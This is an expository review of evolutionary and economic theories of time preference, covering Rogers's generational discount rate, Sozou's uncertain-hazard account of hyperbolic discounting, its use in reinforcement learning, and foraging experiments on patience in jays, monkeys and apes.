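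Economists call the resulting level of saving the golden rule. For a herding family, a bigger herd gives every later generation more milk per person, but each extra cow adds less than the one before because pasture is limited. If the family grows by 1% a year, the herd must also grow by 1% to keep the number of cows per person steady. The family should build up its herd until one more cow, net of losses, adds only 1% of a cow's worth of produce a year. Beyond that point, an extra cow adds less than the family must set aside to keep the larger herd growing at 1%. The owner's risk of death doesn't affect this target because the herd outlives its owner.

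On this account, the discount rate between generations equals the long-run rate of population growth. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart put it between zero and a few per cent a year, based on European population growth since 1500. Collins notes that the upper end of that range assumes preferences can evolve within a few centuries. Prehistoric growth was close to zero, so a rate based on it would be too. Collins adds that rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires.

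### Half a mother's genes

Hansson and Stuart assumed that children are genetic copies of their parents. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Rogers (1994) replaced this assumption with sexual reproduction and got a much higher discount rate.

Imagine a rare gene that makes a woman of 25 give up something that would have helped her survive, so that her daughter gets a benefit when she is 25 herself. At the same age, mother and daughter have the same expected number of births ahead of them. But the daughter has only an even chance of carrying the gene. For the gene to break even, her benefit must be twice as large as her mother's loss, and larger still if the population has grown in the meantime. With T for the length of a generation and i for the yearly discount rate,

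exp(iT) = 2 × exp(rT), so i = (ln 2)/T + r.

A granddaughter has a one in four chance of carrying the gene and benefits after two generations, which gives the same yearly rate. Rogers used a generation length of 28.9 years, based on the population of Taiwan in 1906, and assumed zero growth. This gives a rate of 0.693/28.9, or 2.4% a year. He proposed that this explains long-run real interest rates, which he put at about the same level.

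In practice, a woman who invests in the future can't know which relative will be around to profit. Rogers therefore also calculated what happens if a delayed benefit goes to whichever living person, the woman or one of her descendants, makes it most valuable to her genes. He used birth records from nineteenth-century Utah and a life table with a life expectancy of about 45 years. A woman of 20 who is offered some protection against death at 40 should discount it at these average rates:

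| Her future age | Discount rate per year |
|---|---|
| 20–25 | 5.9% |
| 25–30 | 5.0% |
| 30–35 | 1.2% |
| 35–40 | 0.7% |

The discount rate averages 3.2%, so the benefit at 40 is worth about 53% as much as the same benefit now. The rate is high at first because each year leaves her with fewer births ahead of her. It falls once she is likely to have children old enough to make better use of the benefit than she could. For delays of more than fifty years, people of any age should discount at about 2%.

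In Rogers's curves for delays of five to ten years, children are patient, young adults are very impatient, and older adults are somewhere in between. The discount rate depends almost entirely on the age a person will have reached, so preferences don't reverse. The curves are nearly the same for life expectancies of 20 and 80 years. Rogers assumed zero population growth, so a population with more deaths must also have more births, and the two effects nearly cancel.

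### Why the 2.4% doesn't follow

Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment*, accept that selection should shape time preference but show that Rogers's figure doesn't follow. His formula uses the return on saving to measure how a mother trades her own benefit against her daughter's. This works only if she already saves something for her daughter to use when she reaches the same age, and has adjusted the amount until saving slightly more or less makes no difference.

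The break-even return depends on a mother's age when her child is born. A woman of 20 with a newborn would be saving for 20 years ahead, and doubling her savings in that time takes a return of 3.5% a year. The figure is 2.3% for a woman of 30 with a newborn and 1.7% for one of 40. If all three face the same return, at most one of them is at her break-even point, and the others should save either nothing of this kind or as much as they can.

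Robson and Szentes built an example in which even that one case fails. Animals breed at ages one, two and three but find food only at two. A two-year-old mother can feed her newborns, who store the food and eat it at age one. She can also set food aside for her one-year-old daughter to eat at two, which is the same-age gift in Rogers's argument. Daughter and mother would then be equally well fed at two, so an extra mouthful would do each the same good, but the daughter's benefit counts half as much. If the population is stable and stored food grows to less than double, not even the first mouthful is worth setting aside for the one-year-old.

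Mothers do feed their newborns in this example, and the trade-off in feeding them depends on how much food improves survival at age one and at age two. Those effects could be almost any size, so the example doesn't imply a particular discount rate. Nothing pushes the return on storage towards Rogers's level either, because the food stored for newborns determines that return.

Rogers also measured reproductive value by counting expected future births, which treats all newborns as equal. But in a species where parents make gifts, a child born when its mother is well supplied gets more and leaves more descendants. The correct measure weights each kind of newborn by its long-run contribution to the population. In the example, Rogers's measure leads to too little saving. The 0.53 figure also rests on this measure, so it is at best a rough guide. A third criticism, that Rogers ignored the chance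 of the recipient dying first, applies to the 2.4% figure but not to the age curves, which allow for deaths.

Robson and Szentes keep the method of deriving a parent's preferences from the trade-offs that leave its genes' long-run success unchanged. They show that the parent should maximise the total reproductive value of everyone its choice affects. Relatedness still matters, since a benefit to a child counts half as much as one to the parent.

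But counting a child as half does not necessarily make parents impatient. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, compared sexual and asexual species whose parents divide resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Sexual parents keep more for themselves, so more of them live to the next year, which makes the future worth more to them. Under plausible conditions, this effect dominates and sexual reproduction increases patience.

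### Patience over a lifetime

Chu, Chien and Lee (2010), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, predicted that discounting follows a U shape over an animal's life, starting steep, becoming shallower in midlife and steepening again in old age. In their model, an animal's choices determine its body size and how much energy it produces, as in Mell and colleagues' later model. The young are impatient because they are still growing, and food eaten early builds a larger body that produces more energy for further growth. This benefit shrinks as growth slows, and later the rising death rate makes discounting steep again.

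Rogers predicted nearly the opposite for children, but that model is about protection from death, while Chu, Chien and Lee's is about energy. By Tannira and Bettencourt's calculation, a fixed cut in the risk of death is worth the same at age five as at age ten, because all of the child's births are still to come at both ages. Its value falls only once some births are in the past. A child could therefore be impatient for food and patient about safety.

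Gifts to offspring can produce a different pattern among adults. In Robson and colleagues' model, young adults expect their income to rise, so they expect to give their later children more. An extra unit given later will then help a child less than one given now, so young adults discount future units more than growth and mortality alone would require. Older adults expect their income to fall, so they discount less than those two factors would require, which counters the steep discounting that rising mortality would otherwise produce in old age.

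In *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, Lu, Lu and Lu (2022) found a U-shaped relation between age and discounting among 242 Chinese participants. This fits Chu, Chien and Lee's model better than Rogers's, in which discount rates settle near 2% in old age. But the older and younger participants also grew up in different decades, and meta-analyses conflict on whether discounting changes with age.

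## Why would uncertainty about risk make discounting hyperbolic?

The discount rates in the last two sections depend on an animal's age. But in experiments, people, rats and pigeons of any age discount the near future faster than the distant future. A known, constant hazard can't produce that pattern. In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998), the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou suggested that the hazard may well be constant, but the animal doesn't know how high it is.

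Suppose an animal forages in valleys that all look alike. Half are safe, and rivals strip food patches there at a hazard of 2% per hour. The other half are dangerous, with a hazard of 20% per hour. In a new valley, the animal faces an average hazard of 11% per hour. Out of every 100 patches, 82 last ten hours in safe valleys and 14 do in dangerous ones. A patch that has lasted ten hours therefore has about an 86% chance of being in a safe valley, and the average hazard for such patches is 4.6% per hour. For patches that have lasted thirty hours, it is 2.1%.

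The animal can reason this way before any time has passed. It will only wait through the thirty-first hour if the patch has lasted thirty hours, and a patch that lasts that long is almost certainly in a safe valley. So from the start, the animal should discount the first hour at about 11% and the thirty-first at about 2%.

### Averaging over unknown hazards

Sozou's agent thinks that any hazard from zero upwards is possible and that low ones are more likely. Its belief before it has any evidence, called a prior, is an exponential distribution with mean k:

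p(h) = (1/k) × exp(−h/k).

If the hazard is h, the reward lasts until time t with probability exp(−ht). The discount function is the average of this probability over all the hazards in the prior:

D(t) = ∫ (1/k) × exp(−h/k) × exp(−ht) dh = (1/k) × ∫ exp(−(1/k + t)h) dh,

where h runs from zero to infinity. The last integral equals 1/(1/k + t), so

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic discount function, with k as the average hazard. If k is 0.1 per step, the hazard is below 0.01 in only about a tenth of cases, but those cases account for two-thirds of the rewards still available after 100 steps.

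Surviving is evidence of a low hazard. After t steps without a loss, the agent's belief about the hazard is still an exponential distribution, but its mean falls from k to k/(1 + kt). If k is 0.1, the expected hazard is 10% at the start, 5% after ten steps and 0.9% after a hundred. These expected hazards are also the hyperbolic discount rates at those delays.

The gamma distribution is a more general prior, with a shape parameter, n, that controls how sure the agent is. Its standard deviation is the mean divided by √n. For a gamma prior with mean m, Tannira and Bettencourt give

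D(t) = (1 + mt/n)⁻ⁿ,

with a discount rate of m/(1 + mt/n). Setting n to 1 gives Sozou's hyperbola. As n grows, the agent becomes surer of the hazard, and in the limit the discounting is exponential. Here is the effect for a mean hazard of 10% per step:

| Shape, n | Standard deviation of the hazard | Weight at 10 steps | Weight at 100 steps | Discount rate at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.9% |
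| 4 | 5 points | 0.41 | 0.0067 | 2.9% |
| 20 | 2.2 points | 0.38 | 0.0003 | 6.7% |
| No limit (known hazard) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 10% |

At long delays, the weight an agent gives a reward depends mostly on how likely it thinks very low hazards are. In the valleys, the discount rate never falls below 2%, because no valley is safer than that. Fedus and colleagues also give the formula for a prior in which every hazard between zero and some maximum is equally likely. If the maximum is 20% per step, the mean is again 10%, and a reward 100 steps away gets a weight of 0.05. That is about half the hyperbolic weight, but about a thousand times the weight under a known hazard of 10%.

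A hyperbola falls so slowly that, in a task that never ends, a steady stream of rewards can have infinite total value. Schultheis and colleagues prove that this happens when n is 1 or less. An agent with Sozou's prior therefore can't use total value to choose between getting one berry a day forever and getting two. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end.

Sozou's averaging also assumes that the hazard varies from one animal to the next. Suppose instead that every valley is safe or dangerous in the same years, with equal probability, and that all of a type's reproduction depends on a ten-hour wait. In safe years 82% of its members succeed, and in dangerous years 14% do. The average is 48%, but long-run growth follows the geometric mean, which is 33%, or exp(−0.11 × 10). Selection would therefore favour exponential discounting at the mean hazard, here 0.11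 per hour, however much the hazard varied. Sozou's average is nearly right again if the wait affects only a small part of the type's reproduction. Risks that differ between individuals or between choices therefore explain the hyperbola more easily than good and bad years that affect everyone.

### Does such an agent change its mind?

Whether Sozou's agent is prone to preference reversals depends on whether it learns from the time that has passed.

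Suppose an animal can have six berries in 20 hours or eight berries in 25 hours. One storm would ruin both, and the animal's prior for the hazard of a storm is exponential with a mean of 10% per hour. At the start, the six berries are worth 6/3 = 2 and the eight are worth 8/3.5, or about 2.3, so the animal plans to wait for the eight. Twenty hours pass without a storm. If the animal now applies its original discount function again, the eight berries, still five hours away, are worth 8/1.5, or about 5.3, so it eats the six. But 20 hours without a storm should have lowered its expected hazard to 3.3% per hour. At that hazard, the eight berries are worth about 6.9, which is 14% more than the six, as at the start, so the animal waits as planned.

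The preference stays the same because surviving the first twenty hours raises the value of both options by the same factor. In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen (2008) argues more generally that inconsistency comes from measuring delay from a moving present rather than a fixed date, and not from the shape of the discount function.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, separates risk from pure time preference, the discounting that would remain if every reward were certain. Whatever pattern the hazard follows, an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability sticks to its plans if and only if its pure time preference is exponential. In 1999, the economist Omar Azfar had studied the special case of an unknown constant hazard with exponential time preference. He found that the agent's apparent discount rate falls with delay while its decisions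 stay consistent.

Halevy knew of no study of falling discount rates that had followed participants over time. Researchers asked people about near and distant rewards on a single occasion and assumed that they would later reverse their choices. But an agent that learns about the risk as time passes would give the same answers without ever reversing its choices.

In Halevy's simplest example, people keep some promises and break others. Suppose 20% of promises are worthless. A promise of $110 in a week is then worth $88, so it makes sense to take $100 today. But $100 in 52 weeks and $110 in 53 weeks both carry the same 20% risk, so it makes sense to choose the $110. If the $100 is available after 52 weeks, the promise was evidently good, and it still makes sense to wait another week for the $110.

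Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal, because the animal should become even more determined to wait as the date approaches and nothing has gone wrong. They are right if each patch of berries faces its own storms at the same unknown rate. After twenty hours, two surviving patches are stronger evidence of calm weather than one, and the advantage of the eight berries grows from 14% to 21%. If a single storm would ruin both patches, the preference doesn't change. The animal doesn't switch to the smaller reward in either case.

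Uncertainty about one's own lifespan is a less convincing source of falling discount rates than uncertainty about whether promises will be kept. Human death rates rise with age after childhood, which should make discount rates rise with delay. Halevy points out that people don't know how frail they are, and that each year they survive is evidence of robustness. If this evidence lowers the death rate a person expects by more than ageing raises it, the expected rate can fall with time. With an exponential prior, this requires the initial expected death rate to exceed the yearly growth rate of mortality. Tannira and Bettencourt set that growth rate at 9% in a human example, so a young adult would have to expect a death rate above 9% a year, which is unrealistically high. A more lopsided prior, in which most people are very robust and a few very frail, could meet the condition at lower death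 rates.

Some evidence suggests that doubts about payment matter. Halevy cites a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Alvin Mahrer, in which children chose delayed rewards more often after the researchers had strengthened their trust in the person promising them. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's estimated chance of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with the delay. Sozou's account also requires that people value a reward at its size multiplied by that chance, and so don't dislike the wait itself. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) add doubt about payment to pure time preference and show that it lowers the effective discount rate at longer delays. An experimenter who assumes that participants trust that they will be paid could therefore mistake their doubts for hyperbolic time preference.

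### When rewards may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin wanted to explain actual reversals, such as planning to save for Christmas and then spending the money in summer. They model uncertainty about when a reward will come. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later. Either bush may ripen early, and a flock of crows may eat the fruit at any moment.

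Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 units of energy and are due in 10 hours, and the blackberries are worth 12 and are due in 15. The crows come at a hazard of 10% per hour. Each hour before a bush is due has a 6% chance of being the hour it ripens, so the raspberries have a 60% chance of ripening early and the blackberries have a 90% chance.

After t hours without ripening, the chance per hour of early ripening is q = 0.06/(1 − 0.06t), because the remaining possibilities share all the probability. For a bush worth V that is due in another s hours, with a crow hazard of r, the expected payoff is

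V × [q × (1 − exp(−rs))/r + (1 − qs) × exp(−rs)].

The first term covers early ripening and the second covers ripening on schedule. These are the payoffs if neither bush has ripened and the crows haven't come:

| Hours passed | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 7.79 | 7.77 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 8.5 |

The bird should start at the blackberry bush and switch to the raspberries just before the seventh hour. If there were no chance of early ripening, it should choose the raspberries from the start, because their value would be 3.7, compared with 2.7 for the blackberries.

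At the start, the blackberries will ripen on average only 1.25 hours after the raspberries, because they have so many chances to ripen early. If neither has ripened after nine hours, the raspberries are nearly due, but the blackberries may still need the full six hours. The expected gap has grown to 2.7 hours, which is too long to wait for two more units of energy.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if early ripening is equally likely at every moment and for both bushes, the switch can only go in this direction. They show that the result also holds for other patterns if, at every moment, the sooner reward is at least as likely to turn up early as the later one, but the later one has the greater product of size and chance of turning up early. Without such conditions, the result can fail. For example, if only the raspberries could have ripened in the first few hours and they didn't, the bird has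 less reason to choose them than before.

The blackbird is right to reverse its choice and would lose by committing itself to the blackberries at the start, so the model so far can't explain why people lock their savings away. Dasgupta and Maskin add that an animal can often see how large a reward is and roughly when it is due, but not how likely it is to come early. Selection would then give the animal an urge to switch that suits the typical case. Acting on that urge is a mistake in a laboratory where food always comes exactly on schedule.

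Dasgupta and Maskin compare this with experiments from the 1970s by Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie. A pigeon chose between a small, early meal and a larger, later one, and could change its choice when the small meal was close. Pigeons that had chosen the larger meal often switched to the smaller one, while relatively few switched the other way. Pecking a third key, available at the first choice, removed the chance to switch. Few pigeons pecked this key often in early rounds, but many of those that kept switching learned to use it later. These results fit an inherited urge that pigeons can learn to work around. But the experiments were decades old when Dasgupta and Maskin built their model, so the fit isn't a real test of the model. As they note, a proper test would examine the choices a species faces in the wild and check whether its rewards tend to arrive early in the way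 the model requires.

### Hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning

In 2019, Fedus and colleagues applied Sozou's result to reinforcement learning. They imagine an environment where each episode starts with a newly drawn hazard that the agent can't observe. If the hazards follow Sozou's exponential distribution, any fixed policy earns the same expected total reward as it would in a safe environment with hyperbolically discounted rewards.

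Standard methods can't calculate hyperbolic values directly. Many of them learn a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow it. They update this estimate with the Bellman equation, which sets the current value equal to the next reward plus gamma times the value one step later. This works because the same gamma applies at every step. But with a hyperbolic discount function and k = 1, the weight on a reward halves over the first step of delay and falls by only an eleventh between the ninth and tenth.

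The solution is to learn values for many gammas at once and average them. Each gamma corresponds to one possible hazard, so averaging over gammas is equivalent to Sozou's averaging over hazards. When k is 1, the unweighted average of γᵗ over all gammas between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t). For other values of k, each gamma gets a weight of (1/k) × γ^(1/k − 1), which is concentrated near gamma = 1 when k is small.

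Averaging the discount curves for even a few gammas gives a roughly hyperbolic shape. The average of 0.5ᵗ, 0.9ᵗ and 0.99ᵗ falls by 20% in the first step, 3.5% between steps 10 and 11, and 1% between steps 100 and 101. Fedus and colleagues used a single neural network with a separate output for each gamma. They capped the largest gamma because learning can become unstable when gamma is very close to 1, so their approximate curve falls too fast at very long delays.

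They tested the method in Pathworld, where path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. They trained the agent with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard, then evaluated it with a hidden hazard that averaged 0.05 per step and changed between episodes. The expected reward from path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²), so paths 4 and 5 tie for best. If the hazard were known to be 0.05, path 3 would be best. The best path is therefore longer when the hazard is uncertain than when it is known to equal that average.

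When k matched the true distribution, the average squared error in the hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values was 0.002. An agent with the best single gamma had an error of 0.566. The hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.493 when k was twice its true value and 0.814 when k was half, so with the wrong k it could do worse than an agent with the best gamma. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent was only slightly more accurate than an agent with a gamma of 0.975, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266.

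More accurate values don't always lead to better choices. Fedus and colleagues report that an agent with a gamma of 0.975 also picks the best path in the original test. Its errors in valuing the paths would matter if the best path became unavailable or if the agent had to compare other pairs of paths. The researchers built the hyperbolic discount function into the agent, so the experiment shows that such a function suits uncertain hazards, but not that an agent trained under uncertain hazards would learn one.

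They then tried the method on Atari games, using Rainbow, a strong agent at the time. The hyperbolic version scored better than the original on 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built another version that learned values for many gammas but chose its actions using just one. It did nearly as well, so the gain seems to have come from learning about several time horizons at once, which can give the network a more useful internal description of the game. Fedus and colleagues didn't find this very surprising, since these games contain little of the uncertain risk that would make hyperbolic discounting useful.

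Even that benefit isn't guaranteed. Learning many gammas helped a simpler agent in nine of ten games, but it worked poorly with the Rainbow component that replays the most surprising experiences more often. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) analyses an idealised network with very many extra prediction tasks. In that network, learning with several gammas has the same effect as learning with a single average task, unless the tasks' weights start in separate subspaces.

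Later work has not settled whether uncertain hazards favour hyperbolic agents in complex tasks. *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework* (2021) reports that a different hyperbolic method beat standard reinforcement learning in simulations, though its performance depended on how the researchers designed the rewards and punishments. The paper justifies the method by pointing out that animals discount hyperbolically, not by appealing to uncertainty about hazards.

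Pathworld's agent makes only one decision, so Pathworld can't show a problem that Schultheis and colleagues identify in longer tasks. There, the agent of Fedus and colleagues applies the same discount function at every step, however long the episode has lasted, like an animal that learns nothing from twenty hours without a storm. Schultheis and colleagues instead let the agent's values and policy depend on elapsed time as well as the situation, and tested this on two simulated problems. They too built in the discount function, but their equations imply that if each episode has its own hidden, constant hazard, the best policy becomes more patient as the episode goes on. Training that rewards this policy could produce it only in an agent that can tell how much time has passed.

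## Why are animals and people more impatient than mortality predicts?

In a population of steady size, most of the models so far put the discount rate close to the death rate. Robson and Samuelson compare this prediction with data. Among present-day hunter-gatherers, the yearly death rate rises from about 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty. With near-zero population growth, people should therefore discount at roughly 1 to 4% a year. But the economist Emily Lawrance estimated rates as high as 12 to 20% from household data. At 3% a year, $100 in ten years is worth $74 now, compared with $30 at 12% and $14 at 20%.

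Robson and Robalino think that their rate of 5.5%, which allows for rare catastrophes, covers most estimates from outside the laboratory, but it is less than half of even 12%. Experiments often give rates above 12%. Robson and Robalino doubt that those rates describe behaviour outside the laboratory, and suggest that they may partly reflect how hard the choices are to think about.

The gap is far larger in animals than in people. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, note that a reward in a standard laboratory test often loses half its value to an animal within a few seconds. Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005), in *The ecology and evolution of patience in two New World monkeys*, found that cotton-top tamarins would wait only 7.9 seconds, on average, to get six food pellets instead of two. For an exponential discounter, this is a discount rate of ln(6/2)/7.9,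 or 14% per second. If the risk of death explained this rate, a tamarin would have to expect to live for about seven seconds, but tamarins live for about twelve years.

### Could other dangers make up the difference?

An animal can also lose a delayed meal because a rival takes it, a predator interrupts or the prey escapes. But this would explain the tamarins' choices only if half of all delayed meals were lost within five seconds. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, doubt that interruptions in nature are nearly that frequent, though they add that biologists have hardly measured them. They also cite experiments with birds and with people in which researchers interrupted some of the waits. The subjects didn't choose the smaller, sooner reward more often, although the theory predicts that they would.

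Animals do respond to danger in other settings. Parasitic wasps that detect signs of a short life expectancy lay more eggs in poor hosts instead of searching for better ones. Birds that store food for the winter eat more of it at once if a potential thief is watching. The failed experiments may only show that laboratory interruptions don't resemble the risks these animals face in nature, or the timescales of those risks.

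People seem to expect opportunities to vanish much faster than they expect to die. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, asked 42 students about everyday cases, such as whether a free place on a college course would still be free in a week. On average, they gave the opportunities a 44% chance of lasting. Their estimates rose from 48% to 53% when an opportunity had already lasted a long time rather than a short time, which fits the falling hazards that Sozou's model requires. If people had similar doubts about an experimenter's promise of money, they would discount it far faster than mortality alone would justify. But a promised payment is different from a place on a popular course, and the students didn't judge how likely they were to be paid.

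### When slow growth looks like impatience

Slow expected growth can also pass for steep discounting, because only the difference between the two rates matters in Tannira and Bettencourt's waiting rule.

Suppose two farmers each own a stand of young trees. One expects the timber to gain 10% in value this year and discounts at 12%. The other expects a gain of 1% and discounts at 3%. Both will sell now, and both would wait a year for a bonus of just over 2%. An experimenter can't tell them apart by making such offers, and one who assumes that both expect 10% growth will conclude that both discount at 12%.

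The same problem arises when a reward spoils. A person should seem to discount food more steeply than money, even if their underlying discount rate is the same for both. Tannira and Bettencourt therefore propose experiments that vary how a reward grows, fluctuates or spoils separately from the risk of losing it.

Most people dislike fluctuations in a reward's growth. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, this aversion lowers the reward's effective growth rate by half the agent's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of growth. If a herd grows by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and its owner's risk aversion is 2, a moderate value, the penalty is ½ × 2 × 0.3², or 9 points. The owner then values the herd no more than one that grows steadily at 1%, and will slaughter it if they discount at 3% because of mortality. To an observer who looks only at average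 growth, this owner seems to discount at 12%.

Poverty makes the penalty larger. If a household needs a minimum income m to survive and gets no benefit from income below it, its risk aversion is multiplied by y/(y − m), where y is its income. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the penalty is about 4 points for a rich household, 8 points for one with twice the minimum income and 20 points for one with 1.25 times the minimum. Even without fluctuations, a household near the minimum can hardly save, because it can't afford to give up much today. Standard methods would record this as a very high discount rate. The effect could account for part of Lawrance's estimates, since that study was about poverty and poor households often appear to discount steeply.

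Poor foresight can also imitate discounting. *Myopia and Discounting* describes perfectly patient agents who can only imagine future rewards imprecisely. A sensible agent corrects for this by moving its estimate towards what is typical. Suppose that rewards vary around zero with variance P, and that the error in imagining one has a variance of N for each day of delay. The best estimate after t days of delay is then the imagined reward multiplied by

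P/(P + Nt) = 1/(1 + (N/P)t),

which is the hyperbolic discount function. These agents reverse their preferences as rewards come closer and easier to judge, but they have no wish to commit themselves in advance. They also seem more patient when they have more experience or more time to think, which fits Robson and Robalino's suspicion about experiments.

None of this explains much of the tamarins' impatience. Their pellets don't grow or fluctuate, and after a hundred or more trials the animals have little left to predict. Foraging researchers instead look at what else an animal could do with the time it spends waiting.

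### The cost of waiting

Stevens and Stephens use the example of a woodpecker that searches a tree for insects. The longer it stays, the harder the next insect is to find. If it gets g(t) insects in t minutes and needs τ minutes to reach the next tree, its long-run intake is g(t)/(τ + t) per minute. This is highest when

g′(t)/g(t) = 1/(τ + t).

Suppose each tree holds ten insects and the bird finds 20% of the remaining ones per minute. If the trees are one minute apart, it should leave after 2.9 minutes with about four insects. If they are ten minutes apart, it should stay 7.5 minutes and take about eight. The left-hand side of the equation is the proportional growth rate of the meal, so an observer who explained the bird's departure by discounting would infer a discount rate of 26% per minute in the dense wood and 6% in the sparse one. But this woodpecker doesn't discount at all. It leaves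 because staying means giving up the chance to feed elsewhere.

In many species and habitats, animals do stay longer at each patch of food when the next one is further away.

In the laboratory, animals usually don't maximize the food they get per hour. In the standard test, called the self-control task, an animal repeatedly chooses between a small meal after a short delay and a large meal after a longer one, with a fixed pause before the next choice. The pause corresponds to the woodpecker's flight. A long pause should make the large meal more attractive, but it has almost no effect. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* lists many experiments in which every trial lasted equally long, whichever meal the animal chose. The large meal therefore always gave more food per hour, yet the animals didn't always take it.

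### A short-sighted rule that works in nature

Stephens and Anderson (2001) tested blue jays on both kinds of problem, with the same food and timing. In the self-control task, a jay waited through the pause and then chose between two pellets soon and four pellets later. In the patch task, it waited through the pause, entered a "patch" and received two pellets after a short delay. It could then leave, which started the next pause, or stay a little longer for two more.

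Suppose the pause is 30 seconds, the first two pellets take 5 seconds and two more take another 10. Now consider a jay that compares only the food and time between its decision and its next meal:

| Pellets per second | Two pellets | Four pellets |
|---|---|---|
| True long-run rate, both tasks | 2/35 = 0.057 | 4/45 = 0.089 |
| What the jay compares in the self-control task | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/15 = 0.27 |
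| What the jay compares in the patch task | Leave: 2/35 = 0.057 | Stay: 2/10 = 0.20 |

In the self-control task, the jay ignores the pause, takes the small meal and gets about 206 pellets an hour instead of 320. In the patch task, the same rule correctly makes the jay stay. If the jay leaves, the pause comes before its next meal, so the rule counts the pause.

This isn't an accident of the numbers. Let B₁ and B₂ be the first and second helpings, t₁ and t₂ the times they take, and τ the pause. Staying is better in the long run if

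(B₁ + B₂)/(τ + t₁ + t₂) > B₁/(τ + t₁).

Multiplying out and cancelling gives

B₂/t₂ > B₁/(τ + t₁).

That is exactly the jay's short-sighted comparison. Adding an activity raises an average only if the activity pays better than the average.

The real jays behaved much as this account predicts. Across twelve combinations of delays and pauses, they mostly stayed when staying gave more food in the long run and left when it didn't. In the matching self-control tests, long-run intake had only a weak effect on their choices, and they often took the small meal when the large one was better. Stephens and McLinn later varied the pause and the first delay while keeping their total constant. The jays' choices in the patch task didn't change, which suggests that they treat the two as a single wait.

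The short-sighted rule also produces preference reversals. If the experimenter adds 30 seconds to both delays in the self-control task, the jay compares 2/35 with 4/45 and prefers the large meal. If it can choose again after those 30 seconds, it compares 2/5 with 4/15 and switches to the small one, like the pigeons in the last section. *When is it adaptive to be patient?* predicts reversals whenever waiting makes an animal miss opportunities elsewhere, though their direction depends on whether the animal will face the same choice again.

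Stevens and Stephens call this explanation ecological rationality, meaning that selection favoured a rule that works in the choices animals usually face. If nearly all of those choices are between staying and leaving, a jay that compares long-run rates gets no more food than one that uses the short-sighted rule. It may even get less, because animals judge long intervals less accurately than short ones. For example, 35 seconds is harder to tell from 45 than 5 is from 15. Selection could therefore leave animals with a rule for one kind of task and no general discount rate. Training an agent on a narrow range of tasks could do the same.

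The argument assumes that wild animals rarely face a choice between two meals where taking one rules out the other. Stevens and Stephens think this is likely but don't measure it. A jay might also have separate rules for the two tasks, or try to maximise long-run intake but underestimate the pause. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* mentions evidence of such underestimation in monkeys. If animals do underestimate the pause, the self-control task is again a misleading measure of their patience.

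Blanchard and Hayden tested this more directly by mixing a patch-leaving task and a self-control task within the same sessions for four rhesus monkeys. The monkeys were significantly more patient in the patch-leaving task. Foraging equations with no adjustable parameters predicted their patch decisions well, but the discount rate fitted to their self-control choices predicted those decisions poorly. A monkey that was unusually patient in one task on a given day wasn't reliably more patient in the other. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* reports that people also choose closer to the optimum in a foraging task.

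### Do species that must wait for food wait longer?

If natural tasks shape these rules, species that find food in different ways should differ in patience. Stevens and colleagues compared tamarins with common marmosets, which have similar bodies, brains, lifespans and family groups. Marmosets gouge holes in bark and wait for gum to flow, while tamarins catch insects that may escape. Each monkey chose between two food pellets immediately and six after a delay, and the researchers changed the delay by a second per session until the monkey chose both options equally often. *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience* (Rosati, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) used a similar method to test chimpanzees and bonobos, with grape halves as food.

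| Species | Animals tested | Average wait for three times the food | Compared with maximising food per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarin | 6 | 7.9 seconds | Matches the short-term rate |
| Common marmoset | 5 | 14.4 seconds | Longer than the short-term rate implies |
| Bonobo | 5 | 74.4 seconds | Matches the long-term rate |
| Chimpanzee | 5 | 122.6 seconds | Longer than the long-term rate implies |

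Even the least patient marmoset waited longer than the most patient tamarin. All the monkeys were born in captivity and had never foraged for gum or insects, so the difference is probably inherited. It is less certain that the tamarins match the short-term rate. Stevens and colleagues calculate that a tamarin following this rate would wait 8.6 seconds, but the average eating times imply about 5.3.

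Chimpanzees depend on small, unpredictable patches of fruit, while bonobos live where food is more plentiful. An animal gives up more by leaving a patch when food is scarce, so chimpanzees should be more patient than bonobos. *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes* reports a larger test in which chimpanzees were again more patient, but by a smaller margin. They waited one minute on 64% of trials and two minutes on 55%, compared with 55% and 47% for bonobos.

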